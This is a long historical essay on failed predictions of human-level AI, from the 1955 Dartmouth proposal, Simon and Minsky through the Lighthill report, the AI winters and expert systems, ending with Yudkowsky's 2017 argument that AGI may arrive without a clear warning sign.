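# Failed AI predictions since 1956 and the argument that AGI could arrive without warning

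## The early predictions: Dartmouth, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, 1955 to 1970

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Older writers called it human-level AI, or simply AI. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, claimed that no sign short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is near. On this view, there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, and a lack of agreement among experts is not evidence that it is far off. Skeptics, who doubt that AGI is near, reply that leading researchers from the 1950s onward predicted machines with broad human abilities within a decade or a generation, and that those dates passed without such machines.

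### The Dartmouth proposal

The record usually begins with the proposal that gave the field its name. On 31 August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer, to be funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to find out how machines might use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but programmers' inability to make full use of the machines they had.

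The goal behind this was AGI. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known skeptics, regards AGI as a new label for what AI researchers had wanted since the 1950s. But the four forecast only "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a well-chosen group spent a summer on them. A sound theory of abstraction, or a program that coped with a fragment of English, would have met that forecast. They did not promise to solve any of the problems completely, and they gave no date for a machine that could do everything on the list. The proposal is evidence that they misjudged how hard the work was, but it did not predict AGI by September 1956.

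Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) come to a similar view in *AI prediction case study 1*. They class the proposal as a plan, meaning a claim that a certain programme of work would succeed if carried out, and find little excess in the full text. The proposers knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, that everyday language differs from formal language, and that machines would have to tolerate randomness and error. They also had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody had yet noticed Moravec's paradox, that the reasoning people find hard takes little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. The small size of computer memory was one warning available even then. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected intelligence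 from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was waste.

"Rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong," Armstrong and his co-authors conclude. They added in 2013 that none of the tasks was complete, a claim that is now harder to defend for language. In a more informal post, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, Armstrong wrote that a rational reader in 1955 would probably have thought AI imminent. If so, the predictions didn't fail because of carelessness, and a careful forecaster could make the same error today.

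### Simon's four predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had added a few pages on chess and theorem proving to the Dartmouth plans. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Simon gave a talk he had prepared with Newell. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

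The subject was the difference between well-structured problems, which have numbers, a clear goal and a known method of solution, and ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. Simon told the audience that computers had begun to solve the ill-structured kind with heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps without any guarantee of success. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

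- A computer will hold the world title in chess, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

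These predictions are all narrow. Simon forecast AGI a few lines later, saying that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this.

His confidence rested mainly on the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had designed in 1955 to find proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program compared its current result with the goal and chose steps that reduced the difference, rather than trying every possible chain of steps. According to a web history, *The Program That Proved Theorems Before AI Had a Name*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the original. The three men took this as a finding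 about minds as well as machines. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) tried to explain how people solve problems, and the prediction about psychology follows from that aim.

The rest of the evidence was weaker. In extracts reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon mentions a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, a decent checkers program, some music from the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, and several rudimentary chess programs. He warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few". Newell and Simon's chess program later lost to a ten-year-old. Chess mattered more to this generation of researchers than such results would suggest, because many of them believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human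 thought. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalling this belief.

The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without explaining those words. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) answered his charges one by one. They wrote that they had given no special explanation because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*).

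The ten years ended in November 1967. Simon nevertheless told Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, that everything except the chess prediction had come true on time. By then his wording had changed. The "important new" theorem that a computer would discover and prove had become "a significant mathematical theorem" that a computer would prove, and "considerable aesthetic value" had become "aesthetic interest". Armstrong and colleagues warn against this kind of rewording, arguing that a prediction must be judged as its author first wrote it, whatever the author says about it later.

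Whether and when Simon's prediction about music came true depends on its wording. His evidence in 1994 was that several professional musicians found two computer compositions interesting when he played them recordings without saying who had written them. But he had already reported in the 1957 talk that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. The prediction had therefore met his 1994 standard before he made it, but it has no obvious date under the original standard of acceptance by critics.

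Simon conceded that one could quibble about "most" in his prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein count the prediction as unfulfilled. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which might have been expected to be early, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists adopted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and even that is a weaker outcome than the one Simon predicted.

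Simon admitted that his chess prediction was wrong "by a factor of four". He told Stewart that it would take forty years instead of ten because the great increase in effort he had expected never came. This second forecast proved exact when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997.

It is less clear that the machine won in the way Simon had in mind, by borrowing the strategies of human experts. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, attributed the result to "sheer speed of calculation". Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) disagree about this in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credits brute calculation at 200 million positions a second. Simon and Toshinori Munakata attribute most of the improvement since Deep Blue's 1996 match against Kasparov to better chess knowledge, because its speed had only doubled.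 If the program has about four moves to consider at each turn, doubling its speed adds only log 2 / log 4, or half a move, to the depth of its search. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument explains only why the machine improved between 1996 and 1997, not why it was already strong.

In 1998, a philosopher of computing asked Simon for a reference for his prediction about chess. Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

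The theorem is the hardest of the four predictions to assign a date to, because the date depends on what counts as important and on how much of the discovery belongs to the machine. In the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, a computer checked cases that mathematicians had prepared. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. The *New York Times* treated this as a first and remarked that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy. The Argonne researchers' *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* replied that many of those earlier proofs were quite difficult, so there are also candidates from before 1996.

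Two philosophers of mathematics, Dean and Naibo, were unimpressed by the whole series. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) examines the Robbins proof and two later results in combinatorics, one from 2016 and one from 2024 that was obtained with the help of a large language model. They argue that all three came from brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. All three also concern statements of a simple logical form (Σ⁰₁ in logical notation), which assert that some finite, checkable object exists, so a search that finds the object proves the statement. Dean and Naibo expected the foreseeable results of AI to be of this kind.

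In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had formulated the whole result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Another 706 results followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers by the next day. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the infinitely many points where a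 certain function equals zero, so no single example could have proved it. Dean and Naibo had mentioned both Riemann and Navier–Stokes as examples of open questions. Their mathematical premise, that no procedure can decide every such question, still holds.

Simon's second prediction therefore came true in 2026 on a strict reading, fifty-nine years after its deadline, and in 1996 or somewhat earlier on a lenient one. An even stricter reader might object that people, not computers, had posed the questions.

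### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Unlike the four predictions of 1957, it is both general and dated. People often get its date wrong. For example, AGIRecord, a website that logs failed forecasts, gives 1965 as the year, 1985 as the deadline and Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* as the source. Muehlhauser traces the sentence to a text from 1960, which puts the deadline in 1980.

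The sentence also reads differently in context. Simon was asking which jobs people would hold in twenty years' time, and he answered with the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do a hundred times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, and twice as much nursing. While machines are scarce, an hour of machine time is worth far more in bookkeeping, so people do the nursing even though the machine is better at it. People keep the tasks in which the machine's lead is smallest. Simon expected these to be jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He also expected employees to spend less of their time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

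Muehlhauser goes a little too far when he infers that Simon may not have been talking about AGI at all. Simon separated the two claims with the words "technologically" and "economically", and comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so the economic passage does not retract the technological claim. If anything, "any work" is broader than AGI, because it includes manual labour. In context, Simon was describing an ordinary labour market with different jobs in it, not the end of human work by 1980, as the quotation alone suggests. His list of what would stay with people was rather shrewd, since it anticipates part of Moravec's paradox. The technological claim was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 came anywhere near fulfilling it.

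### Minsky in 1967 and 1970

Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, was cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation means twenty-five or thirty years, the deadline passed in the 1990s. Minsky wrote these words himself, and nobody disputes them.

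People prefer to quote a more dramatic prediction, which appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970 in "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at Stanford. According to Darrach, Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Some months later it would reach genius level, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that he had put this timetable to others in the field, and many thought it wishful and asked for fifteen years.

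Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, according to McCorduck, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser, who assembled the evidence, also cites Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael told McCorduck that his group was switching computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

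The article also contains errors. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors" at the time.

This evidence makes the quotation unreliable, but it does not prove that Minsky was misquoted. Raphael was speaking of the article in general, not of Darrach's conversation with Minsky, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that he had really shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of him endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977. By then both men had seen the 1960s forecasts go wrong.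 The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky's forecast in 1967 was "within a generation", so a forecast of as little as three years in 1970 would have been a large change, which counts against Darrach's account. The 1967 book is enough to show that Minsky was too optimistic, without relying on *Life*.

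### How typical the optimists were

A 1972 survey gives some idea of what the wider field expected. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group's prediction had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022. But the largest group had chosen the longest option, only two years after *Life* had portrayed the field as agreeing that it was a matter of years. The survey did not measure how sure the respondents were, and it came late in the period, when some of the early confidence had gone. By then researchers had run into the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as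 a problem gets larger.

No survey covers the years before 1972. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention when AGI might arrive, but this silence is hard to interpret because doubters may have had less reason to write about it. A few did express their doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961, after McCarthy and Minsky talked about what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

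The mathematician I. J. Good shared Simon and Minsky's optimism. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would lead an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for a machine far beyond any human intellect to 1994, give or take ten years.

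Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of its best-known quotations imply. The evidence is also limited, since only five of the 65 published forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. He tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky after fewer than fifteen hours of study, spent mostly in conversation with them, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than forty.

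## The Lighthill report and the AI winters, 1966 to the 1990s

By the time Michie reported his survey, two branches of AI had lost most of their American funding. One was machine translation. In 1966 a committee working for the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a history by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes.

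The other was neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the simplest kind, the perceptron, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that such simple networks cannot compute certain things. For example, suppose a unit with two inputs should switch on only when exactly one of them is on. The threshold cannot be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, so that either input alone switches the unit on. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. The limit applies only to simple networks, since a network with an extra layer of units can do the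 task, but Russell and Norvig write that money for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing".

The remaining research was mostly in symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules and search. According to many histories, it too entered an "AI winter" in about 1973, a period of reduced funding and confidence after disappointed hopes, usually attributed to a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill.

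### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The largest British group, Michie's at Edinburgh, was also pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four British researchers.

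Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks such as recognising speech, translating or proving theorems. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system, so that psychologists and biologists could compare the models with their data. Category B was a "bridge" between the two, and the B also stood for "Building Robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, such as a chess program.

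Lighthill found some respectable work in automation, but less than its practitioners had hoped for, and he thought it should have to compete with ordinary engineering. Classical control theory, for example, had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that the British authorities accepted would fail less than once in ten million landings. He called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and said that reading handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". The successes came when programmers put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data.

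Lighthill reached a similar verdict on modelling the nervous system. He thought computer models had helped psychologists discard theories that could not be made to work, and that the best models came from people who knew the experimental facts.

He was much harsher about the bridge. Programs for specialised problems gave some encouragement, but the general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed "as remote as ever". Lighthill contrasted this judgement of AGI with letters he had received from "able and respected scientists", who thought that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. So some researchers were still making such forecasts in 1972, at least in private.

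A recent MIT program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, had revived optimism about AI. It could hold a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he doubted that the method would extend to a bigger one. Winograd later judged the program more harshly, saying that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that it was never robust, even within its world of blocks.

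### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of these disappointments, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Chess, which he used as a test case, illustrates the difficulty, though the following arithmetic is not his.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play must consider 35 lines after one half-move (a move by one player), 1,225 after two, about 1.5 million after four and about 1.8 billion after six, which is three moves by each side. Making the computer a thousand times faster adds only log 1,000 / log 35, or about two half-moves, to the depth it can reach.

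A program can look further ahead by ignoring most of the moves. If it could safely narrow the 35 moves to four at each turn, the same 1.8 billion lines would take it more than fifteen half-moves ahead, but it would need to know which four to keep. Lighthill observed that chess programs also relied on a formula for judging positions, which people had built from their own knowledge of the game. He thought the intelligence was human and the computer contributed speed and reliability. These programs played like good English county club players and lost easily to masters.

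Programmers can supply this knowledge for a single game. A general-purpose program would need it for every subject, and the number of ways to combine facts would explode as the program stored more of them. Lighthill reported that most people who studied such work thought it unrealistic to expect that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would be built in the 20th century.

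They were right about the century, but Lighthill's argument rested on the methods of 1972 and did not show that machines could never acquire the knowledge for themselves. He thought learning to recognise words from examples was feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Today's language models get most of their knowledge by learning from examples on a vastly larger scale.

### The replies

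Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "Basic" research into the mechanisms of intelligence, which had its own aims and didn't need to be justified as a bridge. He accepted that nobody could search every path through a large problem, but said researchers had known this for years. He considered it an open question whether better heuristics would overcome the difficulty, and called Lighthill's pessimism almost "an act of faith". He also thought that the failure of "some of the wilder forecasts" had no bearing on the merit of the work. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't justify the forecasts.

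Michie complained that Lighthill had listed the leading Americans, including McCarthy and Minsky, as sources because he had read their work, but had not consulted them. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, and that nobody would give that role to "Building Wind-tunnels". AI researchers were looking for the equivalent theory of intelligence, which he conceded was still "at a primitive stage".

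The other two replies came from researchers who knew the field, and were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh endorsed Lighthill's criticism of the technology, but thought AI's main value lay in precise theories of human thought, a study he suggested calling "cognitive science".

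In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three defenders of the field: Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. In his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the main scientific business of AI, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, whether by animals or machines. Chess, he wrote, requires looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He added that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, was a device for reducing it.

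McCarthy then asked, "Did We Deserve It?", and largely answered yes. He complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Occasionally, someone also invented a general scheme of intelligence and believed that it would fit any problem. In two cases, including Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, this belief had led to published predictions with dates. He wished the inventors would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". But McCarthy had himself made a £250 bet with a deadline. He would lose if chess programs were no better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he wrote that this would leave him disappointed but "not extremely surprised".

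### What happened to the money in Britain

The effect in Britain was a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment and the funding council, which lasted almost a decade, according to the overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*. Some of the histories Muehlhauser read say the government ended its support at all but two universities. Large-scale support returned only after 1982, with the Alvey programme for computing research.

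Whether Lighthill's arguments caused the cuts is less clear. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), a study based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, found that the council had given the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh goes further and says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. That principle would count against the bridge category however well its programs worked.

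Agar also found in the archives a 1964 report by Michie to the government's science funders. In it, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Lighthill's map is so similar that Agar thinks he must have taken it from Michie, directly or indirectly. In 1982 Lighthill, still pleased with the outcome, wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

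If the council wanted a negative report, Lighthill's report is poor evidence that impartial observers had lost faith in AI. The council's preference has no bearing on whether his argument about combinatorial explosion is correct.

### Was there a first AI winter?

The US Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (soon renamed DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had been the main funder of the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. The law grew out of worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Haigh finds it unclear how much, if at all, Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory contributed to a wider collapse.

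Haigh doubts that there was a general collapse. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years of the winter, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven members of the society. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared more and more often in books throughout the decade. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry.

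Membership figures measure interest, and joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh allows that the famous laboratories, whose members wrote most of the memoirs, may have suffered. Together, the evidence suggests a real winter in Britain, a harder time for a few elite American groups, and growth almost everywhere else.

Muehlhauser's sources all agree that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard AGI would be. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, but that when he joined it a few years later the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". So researchers lost confidence in AGI while their field was expanding, which the phrase "AI winter" obscures.

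### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

The next boom, in expert systems, followed Lighthill's advice. An expert system is a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists in one narrow field. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create Dendral, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and went back to the specialists when the program made mistakes.

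The best-known example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The program took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer and produced diagrams of the system (McDermott, *R1*, 1980). It used its rules to go straight to one acceptable arrangement rather than generating and testing many, and so largely avoided the combinatorial explosion. The first release had 480 rules. According to Russell and Norvig, it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), attributes a similar figure to DEC's own boasts about XCON and a related system combined.

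In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present it as a threat to American industry. In 1983 DARPA returned to large-scale AI funding with its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

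In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years. He outlined a worst case for the next five years: the military vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project and every startup fail, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and people rename their research projects. Some were calling this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

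McDermott thought this scenario unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Researchers also changed the names of their work, and research on neural networks continued as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

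Brooks (1988) explained the bust as it was happening in *AI: great expectations*, a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*. He wrote that expert systems were useful but "extremely brittle" in situations outside the narrow range their rules covered, and that broadening the rules had proved "frustratingly difficult". A system for configuring computers, for instance, needs new rules whenever the manufacturer changes its products. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Haigh points out that companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and few could afford to.

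Brooks saw a cycle in this. "With every bust there is a new boom," he wrote. The new boom was neural networks, which he did not expect to solve the world's problems either. As a warning, he recalled a distinguished Stanford professor who had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English.

When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he checked its source, a paper by Bernard Widrow. Widrow's machine had 102 adjustable weights, and he planned one with 1,500. He had written that people would teach such computers "with the language of men" instead of programming them. Brooks, one of the field's most careful skeptics, had inferred both the conversation in English and the link to the following year's machine, which made a failed prediction sound worse than it was. He pleaded "guilty to overstating" what Widrow said, but he still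 thinks Widrow's hopes were wildly premature, because realising them took decades of work and more than a billion times as many weights.

### Sixty-five forecasts

Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products, rather than experts announcing that AGI was near. A 1982 *Fortune* article asked whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but dealt mostly with how hard even simple programs were. It warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple program that works as the start of a road to real machine intelligence. One more ambitious exception was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1983 as an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that the first stage would take 2,000 person-years, but the program never became the independent learner he had envisaged.

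The published forecasts support Muehlhauser's reading. Of the 65 in the collection he examined, five are by early AI scientists from before 1971 and only three are from between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of those three, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Both men extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match the human brain, and their forecasts had little to do with expert systems. Another 18 of the 65 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

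This collection is a poor sample. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled the original version, and most of the forecasts were ones that people in those circles could easily find. Muehlhauser found several forecasts it had missed. Lighthill's correspondents of 1972 and the 27% in Michie's survey who expected human-level machines within twenty years also fall within the supposed gap. The next survey of experts that Muehlhauser knows of was in 2005. Some researchers may have gone on expecting AGI soon without publishing a date.

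Even with these allowances, experts have not "always" said AGI was near. Many leading researchers said so between 1956 and about 1973, but few did over the next two decades, and the senior people on the 1984 panel were trying to lower expectations. The bust of the late 1980s shows that companies and governments can badly overestimate what an AI technique will do for them, but it adds very little to the list of failed AGI forecasts.

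## How the record became an argument: Yudkowsky, Brooks and Mitchell, 2017 to 2021

Muehlhauser studied the old forecasts partly because he had heard the argument that experts had overhyped AI before, so their current forecasts were probably too optimistic as well. By the time he published in 2016, the argument could also be applied to newer forecasts. Shane Legg, co-founder of the company DeepMind, had predicted in 2008 that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, and Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2015 that Facebook aimed to do better than people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had rapidly improved speech and image recognition since about 2010. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

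### Yudkowsky and the smoke-filled room

In October 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended it to supporters. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for safety work to be useful yet. He thought they were implicitly planning to wait for a sign that AGI was close and then start.

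Yudkowsky began with an experiment from 1968. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups of three never reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so they all see calm faces.

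Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm ends this paralysis by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would create that common knowledge about AGI. There might be many signs that AGI was close, but people would always be able to dispute what those signs meant.

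Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Chess was one of these, and Deep Blue's victory therefore revealed more about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a more serious sign of progress because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could argue Go had turned out to be easy too.

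Yudkowsky's historical cases concern people who were about to succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that outsiders have even less chance of seeing a breakthrough coming, because its timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, not what the average researcher knows. Fermi's case is weaker evidence, since someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten.

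Ernest Rutherford made a different mistake in 1933, when he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists then had to split atoms by bombarding them with other particles. Yudkowsky suspected that Rutherford judged how far off atomic energy was by how hard the work was with the tools he had. He suspected that AI researchers did the same, spending months getting a program to work and concluding that AGI must be decades off. But tools improve quickly. He guessed, partly from replies on Twitter, that one computer science graduate could by then do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

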